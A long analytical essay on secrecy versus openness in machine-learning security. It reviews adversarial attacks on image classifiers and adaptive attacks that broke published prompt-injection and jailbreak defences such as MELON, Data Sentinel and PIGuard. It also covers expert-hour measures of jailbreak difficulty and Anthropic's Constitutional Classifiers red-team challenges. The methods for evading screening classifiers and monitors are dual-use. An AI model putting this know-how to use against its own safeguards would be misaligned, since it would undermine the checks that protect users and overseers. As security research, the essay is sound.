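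Fenaux and colleagues measured the value of this knowledge by comparing two games. In the Nash game, both sides choose without knowing the other's choice, and the outcome is an equilibrium in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. In the Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. If the attacker does better in the Stackelberg game than in the Nash game, transparency has harmed the defender.

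For one attack, VNI-FGSM, the error rates on ImageNet were:

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who must reveal his choice of model should use a defended one. The attacker then picks a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41 per cent. A defender who can keep his choice secret does slightly better by choosing at random and using an undefended model 21.53 per cent of the time. The error rate is then 36.07 per cent whichever substitute the attacker picks, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points.

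In this example, leaving a model undefended helps because undefended models make fewer mistakes on ordinary images. An attack built on a defended substitute adds 10.62 points to the undefended models' error rate and 8.07 points to that of the defended models, but the undefended models start from a lower rate and still make fewer errors under attack.

Across all nine attacks and both image collections, the defender lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points through transparency in 11 of 18 cases and nothing in the other seven. A real attacker would also choose the most effective attack available. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed this, the defender lost nothing through transparency on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

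These effects are small, especially compared with another of their findings. Earlier benchmarks built transfer attacks only on undefended substitutes. An attacker who could also use defended ones raised the error rate of defended models by a further 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. Using defended substitutes therefore helped the attacker far more than knowing which defence the developer had chosen. A developer who relied on the old benchmarks would have overestimated how hard his model was to attack, whether or not he kept its defence secret.

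The comparison also depends on a rule in the Stackelberg game that the transparent defender must commit to a single choice and cannot announce that he will choose at random. If he published the whole procedure, including the figure of 21.53 per cent, and hid only which model was randomly drawn for each image, the attacker would still do no better than 36.07 per cent. Kerckhoffs's principle permits hiding the result of the draw, which can be repeated for every image and so is much closer to a secret key than to a secret design.

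Even this secret would be hard to keep from an attacker who could send test images and study the model's answers. Fenaux and colleagues assume the attacker gets only one attempt, on the grounds that owners guard their models' parameters and can limit queries.

### How far the two results conflict

The two studies give seemingly contradictory advice because they model different stages of an attack. A fully open developer in Park and Park's sense would document his defences, whereas Fenaux and colleagues find that revealing even their existence can do harm. In Park and Park's model, nobody has found the flaw yet, and openness affects who will look for it. In Fenaux and colleagues' model, the attacker already has nine working methods and only has to choose among them. That model includes no honest searchers to help the defender, who never learns or repairs anything.

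Each model therefore leaves out the main effect in the other. If an honest searcher reported one serious flaw in time, the benefit could easily outweigh a loss of 0.34 points, but neither study puts the two on a common scale. For the secret that Fenaux and colleagues studied, a developer could mostly follow both studies by publishing the design and inviting people to test it while concealing each random choice of model. The conflict is harder to avoid with a defence that depends on attackers not knowing how it works, because opening it to honest searchers may defeat it before anyone has found a replacement.

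### Attackers with limited programming ability

Both studies assume quite capable attackers. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, asks what a defender could gain from an attacker's lack of ingenuity. Shannon wanted ciphers to withstand an enemy with unlimited computing power. Modern cryptographers assume limited computing power but still assume that the enemy will find any practical attack that exists. Pavlovic calls such an attacker an "omnipotent programmer" and points out that real attackers do not have this ability.

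People sometimes rely on attackers not knowing how a defence works. A child-proof lock usually has no key, and keeps toddlers out only because they can't work out the mechanism. DVD makers encrypted films to prevent copying, but every disc also had to contain the key, or nobody could have played it. This stopped most customers, who didn't know where to look, but not experts. The encryption was also so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key by trial and error within 18 seconds.

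Pavlovic proposes a measure called logical complexity, which counts the steps it takes to work out an attack from a description of the system, rather than the steps it takes to run the attack, as computational complexity does. He defines the logical distance D(S, A) as the running time of the fastest of the shortest programs that turn the code of a system S into the code of an attack A. He requires the programs to be short to exclude any that already contain the attack and merely print it. A system is logically secure if D(S, A) is large for every attack A.

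This is close to a formal definition of discovery cost. The excluded program prints an attack that someone else has worked out. It corresponds to reuse, and it runs fast no matter how hard the attack was to find.

Pavlovic's example uses a famous open problem, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that the answer is no, written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Pavlovic imagines a security system that can only be broken by an attack that would also yield a proof. The attack very probably exists and might be easy to run, but the best mathematicians have not yet found what they would need to construct it. He suggests that such a system could safely protect a bank account holding a million dollars, since the proof carries a prize of the same amount.

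The comparison with the prize works for one account, but not if a thousand banks used the same system and one attack opened them all. The protection would come from the obscurity of the attack rather than the design, since Pavlovic assumes that the attacker can read the system's code because reverse engineering usually succeeds. He doesn't construct a practical system with this property, and leaves much of the theory to future work.

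Pavlovic does favour some concealment by the defender. In a toy game about territory, a defender who only pushes back wherever he is attacked eventually loses. A defender who gives up a little ground to lure the attacker in and study his behaviour wins in the long run, if the defender starts with enough ground and the attacker takes every bait. Real defenders do something similar with honeypots, decoy systems set up to study intruders. A honeypot is useful only while attackers don't recognise it, so there is a reasonable case for keeping it secret even if the design of the systems it protects is public.

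### The case for withholding details

AI companies generally don't reveal how they collect data and train their models, although Fenaux and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted openness about defences. Hall and colleagues collect the main arguments against disclosure. Companies may invest less if competitors can copy their methods, and people who want to misuse a model may learn how from a detailed account of it. They reply that computer security became much more open over industry's objections without crippling the industry. They accept that attackers may well have a harder time if a company builds the best protections it can and then keeps the design private. But they object to relying on that difficulty, because doing so can give a false sense of security and because, in their view, long experience shows that secrecy tends to make designs worse.

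The trade-secret argument may justify secrecy, but it doesn't bear on whether the system is hard to attack. Companies have stronger arguments for secrecy, partly because machine learning differs from ordinary software. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, so fully disclosing how the system works could expose the people in the data. Developers also optimise models for particular measures, and people can game a measure once they know it. Suppose a company scores each request for signs of misuse and blocks those above a threshold. If it published the scoring rule, attackers could adjust their requests offline until they scored just below the threshold. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its details are public. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better model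 for AI than computer security is, since flaws in AI and biosecurity are similarly hard to fix.

The companies can go further by using Park and Park's own reasoning. Park and Park give honest and malicious searchers the same search cost, but a company can lower it for honest searchers alone by giving trusted testers the design, technical help and legal protection. In the invented case, if this cut the honest searcher's cost from 20 to 2, he would expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = +3 and would search. The malicious searcher, whose cost would still be 20, would expect 30, compared with 50 from an open system and 80 if secrecy had kept the honest searcher out. On these numbers, a closed design with good access for testers is better for the defender than either full openness or full secrecy.

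This is probably the best case for withholding details, but it requires the company to let in enough capable testers and act on what they find. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage such research, and that some researchers have had to redact their findings. These terms mostly deter people who obey them. A company that keeps its design secret and also discourages outside testing is in the position Park and Park warn about. But open code also improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws promptly, according to the security specialist Bruce Schneier, whom Hall and colleagues cite.

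Companies can also publish some information and delay or withhold the rest. In coordinated disclosure, which is standard practice in computer security, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the developer has had time to repair it. This works less well when no repair is expected, and with models it may be unclear whom to tell. For instance, if a model has memorised private records, the flaw affects the people in those records as well as the developer. Hall and colleagues also want developers to state precisely which threats a system does not protect against. A company could publish such a statement for its customers without revealing its training data or scoring rule.

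## Experiments in which researchers try to break defences

When researchers test a defence for a machine learning system, they usually let the attacker know how it works, even though real attackers might never learn the design. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) base their guidelines for such tests on Kerckhoffs's principle. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's method will stay secret, even if the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs.

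### What a test with full knowledge can show

A defence is robust only if no attack within its threat model succeeds. For an image classifier, one common measure of the damage an attacker could do is

average over (x, y) of max L(f(x′), y), for all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε.

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and f is the classifier. The attacker may replace x with any image x′ whose distance D from x is below the limit ε, and the loss L measures the classifier's error on x′. The measure uses the worst permitted change to every image.

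Testers can rarely compute the maximum damage an attacker could do, so they estimate it by attacking the system. An attack that does damage proves that the maximum is at least that high. A failed attack may have been a poor one, like the attack on PDF detectors that worked for one file in four thousand. Random testing is even less informative. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a failure, but an attacker who looks for one may find it quickly.

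If a researcher who knows a defence's whole design tries hard to break it and fails, attackers who know less will probably fail too, because they can't do anything the researcher couldn't. If the researcher succeeds, a working attack exists, but an ordinary attacker may not have the knowledge or computing power to find it.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for tests in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. In their view, passing such a test is a bare minimum and doesn't show how the defence will do against better attacks. The tester has to ask why the new defence might stop existing attacks and then design one that avoids the obstacle. Running well-known attacks with their standard settings isn't enough, because other researchers tuned those settings against earlier defences.

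### Gradient masking

Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, and many early defences worked by making the gradient useless, which is called gradient masking. Several of these defences looked strong but were not. Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of every pixel to the nearest ten before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the measured gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But a change of ten still alters the classifier's input, and the images that mislead it still exist.

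An attacker who doesn't know the defence can get around it by training a substitute model whose output changes smoothly. The attacker uses the substitute's gradient to alter images, then submits those images to the real system. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers defeated distillation this way, a well-known defence that trains one network on the output probabilities of another.

An attacker who knows the defence can get around it with less work. In the rounding example, the attacker can leave out the rounding when computing the gradient and restore it when checking whether the altered image works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed a general version of this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They showed that most of the defences they examined depended on obscuring gradients, and argued that testers should not artificially limit the attacker's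 computation, for instance to fewer than several thousand steps.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later attacked thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) cite both works as evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at leading conferences. They also complain that researchers forgot this when they turned to language models, and that developers were testing defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or running generic automated attacks on small budgets.

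### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
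| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | About 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A secret check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

The rates cannot be compared across defences because the tests differed. Some measured jailbreaks and others prompt injection, and for each defence Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They also left out defences that lock in an assistant's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attack could not succeed against these in most of the chosen scenarios.

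All the attacks repeat the same cycle: propose some inputs, score the results, keep the best and use them to propose more. The four families differ in who or what does the proposing:

- **Gradient-based attacks** use the model's internal values to choose replacement words. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable for language models and used one only on RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model through rewards. For each target, it ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and it could read how the defence worked.
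- **Search** has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, while another model rates the results from 1 to 10. Each search could use up to 800 queries.
- **Human red teaming** took the form of a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Humans did best, with at least one participant succeeding in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. Humans had an advantage in this comparison, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

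### How much effort the attacks took

These results show that the defences can be broken, but not what it costs to break them. Nasr and colleagues state that their aim was "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense". They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, as is usual in security research, and asked only whether each defence was effective.

They argue that a moderate cost is not enough. Cryptography also relies on computational difficulty, but breaking a good cipher would take more computation than any current technology can deliver. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) can break in 24 hours doesn't provide this kind of security.

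Whether a day of such work would deter an attacker depends on what they could gain. At a hypothetical price of $3 per GPU-hour, 64 GPUs would cost $4,608 for the day. An attacker who made $1.50 from each use, as in the earlier example, would recover that after 3,072 uses, but few people would spend that much to read one stranger's calendar. Nasr and colleagues are right that the defence is not cryptographically secure, but it might still deter attackers with little to gain.

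They also report how many queries the search needed, a rough measure of the effort. The table covers two models acting as assistants with access to tools such as email. The median number of queries is for successful searches only.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: success | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
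| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro and no added defence, the median number of queries was 13. Spotlighting raised it by one. PIGuard more than tripled it and stopped 29 per cent of the searches, but it also reduced the share of users' ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74 to 39 per cent. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini, without any added defence, raised the median to 58, a larger increase than any of the seven defences produced with Gemini.

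Several defences also seem to have made the search less successful against GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several parallel runs for each scenario, would overcome this. They did not test this, but they may well be right, since results varied a lot between runs. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so running each one for longer would probably help less.

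Nasr and colleagues concede that screening models are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but argue that such a model should be treated as only one limited part of a defence.

### MELON and the value of secrecy

MELON is the only defence for which Nasr and colleagues compare attack searches with and without information about its design. It protects an assistant from prompt injection by running each task twice. The first run is normal. In the second, MELON replaces the user's request with a dummy request to summarise the material the assistant's tools returned. If the assistant tries to take the same action in both runs, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user, and MELON raises an alarm.

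The design works best if attackers don't know about the second run. Nasr and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.3-70B, a language model whose weights are public:

| Attack on MELON | Success |
|---|---|
| Fixed, ready-made attack | 23% |
| Search without knowledge of MELON | 76% |
| Search with full knowledge of MELON | 95% |

The search without knowledge happened to find instructions that the assistant followed in the first run but not in the second. The search with full knowledge soon learned to write instructions that applied only to the first run.

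Keeping the design secret therefore left 24 per cent of scenarios protected instead of 5 per cent. The effect was much larger than Fenaux and colleagues found for image classifiers, where revealing whether a model was defended worsened the defender's result by about one percentage point at most. Their attacker could use the information only to choose between existing methods, while the search against MELON could use it to design a new one.

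Most of the attacker's gain came from searching for an attack instead of using a ready-made one, which added 53 points. Knowing the design added another 19. Even if the developer kept MELON secret, an attacker who could try repeatedly and see the results would still succeed in about three out of four scenarios. Knowing the design might have helped more if the attacker had only one attempt or could not see what the assistant did, but the experiment did not test this.

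The 19 points are also hard to recover once the design leaks. The developer can change the dummy request, but an attacker can make the injected instructions depend on the user's real request, as one of the successful attacks did. The size of the gap is approximate because the measurement comes from one model and a search whose results vary between runs.

The organisers of the human competition did not tell participants which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Participants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON. However, they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions as it worked, which real attackers often can't do.

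MELON made successful attacks rarer in some cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4 per cent with it. At those rates, a success would take an average of 9 submissions without the defence and 250 with it. With GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, the rate rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.4 per cent. Participants differed widely in skill and effort, so these rates don't measure how many submissions a capable attacker would need. They do show that a defence can fail against a determined group and still make other attackers spend much more time.

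### Defences with a secret key

A secret key might offer better protection than a secret design. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep a small secret if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker who can query the system can't extract any information about it. A defence that draws fresh random numbers for each input can meet both conditions. Always adding the same secret numbers to the classifier's output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can find the numbers by subtraction.

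Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a defence for image classifiers that uses a secret key. The key determines how the system shuffles the pixels of every image, and the developer trains the classifier on images shuffled the same way. The attacker may know the architecture and the training data and may see the classifier's answers, but has no access to the key or the shuffled images.

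They tested it on small pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, using attacks that follow gradients:

| Pictures and classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 1.0% | 92.1–100% |
| Digits, keyed | 1.4–3.0% | 8.6–18.0% |
| Clothing, ordinary | 7.5–8.6% | 60.6–100% |
| Clothing, keyed | 11.2–11.5% | 12.1–27.5% |

The improvement is large, and guessing the key by trying every order would take far too long, because the 784 pixels in each picture can be arranged in more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways. But like the number of keys in Shannon's substitution cipher, this number matters only if the attacker has no better method than guessing.

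An attacker who can see the classifier's answers may not need the key. He could use the answers to train a substitute model or to estimate which changes to an image matter. Attackers had already defeated gradient masking in this way. Taran and colleagues tested only gradient-based attacks and left other kinds for future work, so their results don't rule out these attacks. They also acknowledge that an attacker who could see the shuffled images would easily discover the key.

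The key is not very easy to replace either, because a classifier trained on one order of pixels needs retraining for another. Taran and colleagues suggest giving each device its own key, so that each self-driving car, for example, would have a different classifier. This could make an attack harder to reuse, even if it did little to prevent the first one, because an image developed against one car might not work on the next.

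An attack on a later defence, Data Sentinel, shows that an attacker may not need to find the secret. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under examination. If the model fails, Data Sentinel flags the text as containing instructions that distracted the model. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce text that redirected the assistant being protected to another task but still let the detector repeat the word. The assistant then did the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as an assistant without the defence. The attack did not depend on the secret word, so changing it would not have helped.

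The attacking model did badly against Data Sentinel at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and improved rapidly. A tester who stopped before this improvement would have wrongly reported that Data Sentinel was robust. Against other defences, the scores rose more gradually, so a tester would have had some warning.

### Retraining against a fixed defence

When a defence applies the same change to every input, an attacker who knows the change can train on examples of it. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) tested this on their own defence in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*. Cloud providers rent out FPGAs, which are chips that users can rewire for a particular task. If two customers shared one, the first could measure small voltage changes while the second's image classifier was running, and use a model to work out what kind of image it was processing.

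The voltage reveals roughly how many ones each pixel's brightness value has in binary. The defence therefore uses a fixed table to replace every value with another that has a different number of ones. Values run from 0 to 255, and the table may change them by up to 30, 60 or 90.

In a first test on six images, the defence appeared to help. Seven versions of the attacker's model made 16 correct identifications out of 42 without the defence, and 6 out of 42 with the 30-level table. In a simulation with 50,000 images, however, the same table barely affected the attacker. The accuracy of one of the attacker's models, VGG-19, fell from 63.6 per cent to 60.6 per cent. Only the small test used measurements from a real chip, which may explain part of the difference, but six images are also too few to support a general claim.

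The 90-level table did reduce the attacker's accuracy. Etim and colleagues then gave his models a short period of further training on images altered by the same table:

| Attacker's model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 52.9% | 54.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| MobileNet V3 | 48.4% | 54.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 45.5% | 56.5% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 66.6% | 71.5% |

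All five models improved. With the weaker tables, where the attacker had lost little accuracy, retraining changed the results by between −3.2 and +4.4 points. The defence also hurt the classifier's owner far more than the attacker. With the 90-level table, the accuracy of the owner's VGG-19 fell from 72.4 to 2.4 per cent.

Etim and colleagues conclude that their table merely obscures the data, and that a robust defence would need changes that are random or depend on the input. A secret table would have prevented the attacker from preparing training images in advance. But there was little to protect, since VGG-19 was 63.6 per cent accurate without the defence. Even before retraining, the strongest table lowered that accuracy by only 10.7 points.

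### Whether the tests assume too much

The attack on shared FPGAs also shows that researchers sometimes give the attacker a lot of help. Amazon currently assigns each FPGA to one customer at a time, so an attacker could not share a chip with a victim there. Etim and colleagues ran the victim's circuit at 25 MHz, slower than the 100 to 300 MHz typical of cloud accelerators, and amplified the signal. They disclose all of this and present the attack as a proof of concept.

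Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers often assume an attacker who already has the model or can query it without limit, and that this has become a general problem. They say the assumption ignores the monitoring, passwords and account restrictions that protect the system around the model. A proposed defence then has to be almost perfect and work inside the model, while an attack only has to succeed once under favourable conditions. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences in the 2023 programmes of two major security conferences.

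One of Eykholt and colleagues' examples is an attack on a system for detecting improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detector's inner workings and some or all of the access log. With the whole log, the attacker gets the target record past the detector 77 per cent of the time, and the extra requests made as cover always pass. With partial knowledge, the rates fall to 70 per cent for the target record and 25 per cent for the cover requests. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that even 30 per cent of a week's log would be 24,749 requests, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. They also doubt that a doctor or nurse could get access to the detector without help from technical staff, who might be able to bypass it entirely.

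To show what monitoring can do, Eykholt and colleagues ran two standard attacks on an image classifier already trained to resist them. PGD uses the model's gradient, while Square needs only its outputs. Each attack had 100 trials, and without monitoring every trial eventually succeeded. The researchers then added Blacklight, a detector that stores recent queries and raises an alarm when a new one closely resembles them. With Blacklight running, PGD evaded detection and succeeded in 7 trials, and Square in 13. The detector raised no false alarms on three collections of ordinary images and voice commands totalling more than 130,000 items.

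The attacker can adapt to this as well by sending harmless images between his test images, so that the detector may no longer hold the earlier ones when the next arrives. With 35 harmless rounds between test images, PGD succeeded in 25 trials and Square in 23. Eykholt and colleagues report that the attacks almost always succeeded with longer gaps. They argue that the extra queries take time or money, and that an attacker who underestimates the detector's memory gets caught and alerts the defender.

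This is a good argument for monitoring, but it doesn't justify testing monitoring only against people who are unaware of it. The memory in the experiment held 50 queries, and an attacker who knew that number could choose a long enough gap from the start without having to guess. The defender could vary the number and keep it secret, which would make it more like a key, but the attacker could still use longer gaps, which would require more queries. Eykholt and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could use ordinary-looking queries to train a substitute and then develop the attack offline, where the monitor can't detect it.

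The rules for adaptive testing already meet most demands for tests that account for an attacker's limited resources. Carlini and colleagues say that researchers should attack a defence only within the threat model its developer has stated, which can include a limit on queries. A developer can therefore claim, for example, that a system withstands an attacker who knows the monitoring method but can send only 1,000 queries before losing his account. Testers can try to refute that claim without assuming unlimited access. If they succeed by opening more accounts, the developer has to explain what prevents a real attacker from doing the same.

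The objection is stronger when people use a successful test to predict what real attackers will do. Eykholt and colleagues want attack papers to state what an attacker would need to carry out the attack on a real system. Nasr and colleagues suggest also studying how efficiently an attacker could achieve results like theirs. An operator would learn much more about ordinary attackers from success rates at several budgets, with and without knowledge of the defence, than from a single success rate at the largest budget.

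## Measuring attack difficulty in expert hours, attempts and prize money

Testers mainly measure an attack's difficulty by timing the first success, counting attempts, calculating the share of participants who succeed, or offering a prize and seeing whether anyone claims it. All four estimate how hard an attack is to find, but the same system can look fragile on one measure and strong on another.

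### Expert hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading language models, often with the companies that make them. It has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, so it compares systems by how long its experts needed to find them. The starkest comparison in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is between two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that made the first model answer questions about biological misuse. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

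The expert broke the first model with a technique that was already public, but had to develop a new one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore mostly measure how long it takes to reuse a known jailbreak, while the seven hours measure how long it takes to find a new one. Blocking public techniques is a real improvement, but a new jailbreak for the first model might also have taken hours if there had been no public one to copy.

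Time to first success also leaves out what the tester learned beforehand. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading companies. The seven hours include none of that time. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. AISI also gives only one time for each model, and another expert might have needed two hours or twenty.

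The time depends heavily on what the tester asks for and how he reaches the model. Davies gives these approximate figures:

| What differs | Harder target | Easier target |
|---|---|---|
| Topic (same model) | Biological misuse: 5 hours | Other harmful requests: 10 minutes |
| Company (latest models) | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Access | Closed model | Open-weight model: 15 times easier |

Companies often build extra monitoring for one topic, which doesn't protect against misuse in others. AISI adds that biological misuse may be easier to block because such requests have fewer legitimate uses. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so attackers can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse and switch off any separate monitor.

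To check whether more capable models are harder to attack, AISI also compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so the scores accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. Davies sees a slight upward trend but attributes gains like the 40-fold one to companies' investment in safeguards. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it can't. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to attack.

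More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for topics other than biology, but the two figures are for different models, so the gap may reflect better safeguards for hacking or a model that is better defended overall.

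### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported much larger totals for a defence called Constitutional Classifiers, a set of models that screen a chatbot's conversations. In the original version, one classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks the chatbot's answer as it is produced and can stop it partway. Anthropic trains both on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

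Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part over two months. Participants knew the system's architecture and had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single jailbreak that answered all ten, with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards, would earn $15,000, but nobody found one. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unprotected model's, no tester got answers to more than six questions, even across all of their reports combined.

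Anthropic usually describes the testers' effort as more than 3,000 hours, but this is an estimate, because nobody timed them directly. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of equal length and counted every block in which a tester sent a query. They chose the block length that made these counts best match the hours that 69 testers had reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which may be too high if the testers overstated their hours.

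The 4,720-hour total averages about 26 hours per active tester, and many testers probably tried the same well-known tricks. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a steady rate, 4,720 hours without one would be good evidence against a rate above one per 1,600 hours, but quite compatible with a rate of one per 3,000 hours.

The prototype was also too strict to deploy, since it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model without classifiers, and used 23.7 per cent more computation. Sharma and colleagues tested this version on jailbreak prompts they had generated automatically, which succeeded 86 per cent of the time without classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The invited testers never attacked this version, so their 3,000 hours are not evidence of its strength.

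One report from the invited programme at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it exploited a software error that let up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) through after the classifier had raised an alarm. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the fault was not in the classifiers. That makes sense in an evaluation of classifiers, but the error would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

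### The public challenge

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

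Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bug bounty that produced one universal jailbreak. This seems to mean the public challenge, since the invited programme produced none. The two results don't really conflict. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the invited programme would have had a 28 per cent chance of finding none in its 4,720 hours, and the two used different questions.

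A team of two found the universal jailbreak. Working around the clock for the whole week, they could have spent at most 336 hours on it between them. The 3,700 hours include everyone who failed, so that total is useful to a defender who wants to know how often a large crowd will find something. Someone deciding whether to attack would care more about how long the successful team took, which Anthropic doesn't report.

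Measured difficulty also depends heavily on what counts as success. The software blogger Willison was disappointed that the invited programme looked only for universal jailbreaks, because an attack that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise needs reliable answers for nearly every step of a long procedure. They assume from their best tester's results that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps and one try at each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

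This argument is weaker if the attacker can keep trying. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, two of the four winners used several jailbreaks to pass the eight levels. A third had a nearly universal jailbreak but had to feed the model parts of an answer. Anthropic's headline figure is one universal jailbreak, but four participants got detailed answers to every question. The difference matters most when a jailbreak is reused, since a universal one would probably also work on the next user's questions.

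### The 2026 successor

Attackers could get past the original classifiers by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model word its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a classifier that reads question and answer together. To save compute, the final system first screens every conversation with a probe, a small test of the model's internal activity, and sends only about 5.5 per cent of traffic on to the larger classifier.

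Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They compared four systems:

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost of the defence | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
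| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final system's extra computation at about 1 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent for the 2025 version. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. This second comparison is less reliable, because the 0.38 per cent was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Compared with the rebuilt version of the earlier design, refusals fell by only about a third.

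The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. Testers found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The final system may well be the strongest of the four, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If it had been no better than the earlier design, testers would still have found at most one high-risk vulnerability about 12 per cent of the time. Universal jailbreaks are even rarer. Testers found four against the earlier design in 695,000 queries, and at that rate they would have found none in 198,000 queries about a third of the time. These estimates treat queries as independent, which they aren't, so the true uncertainty is larger.

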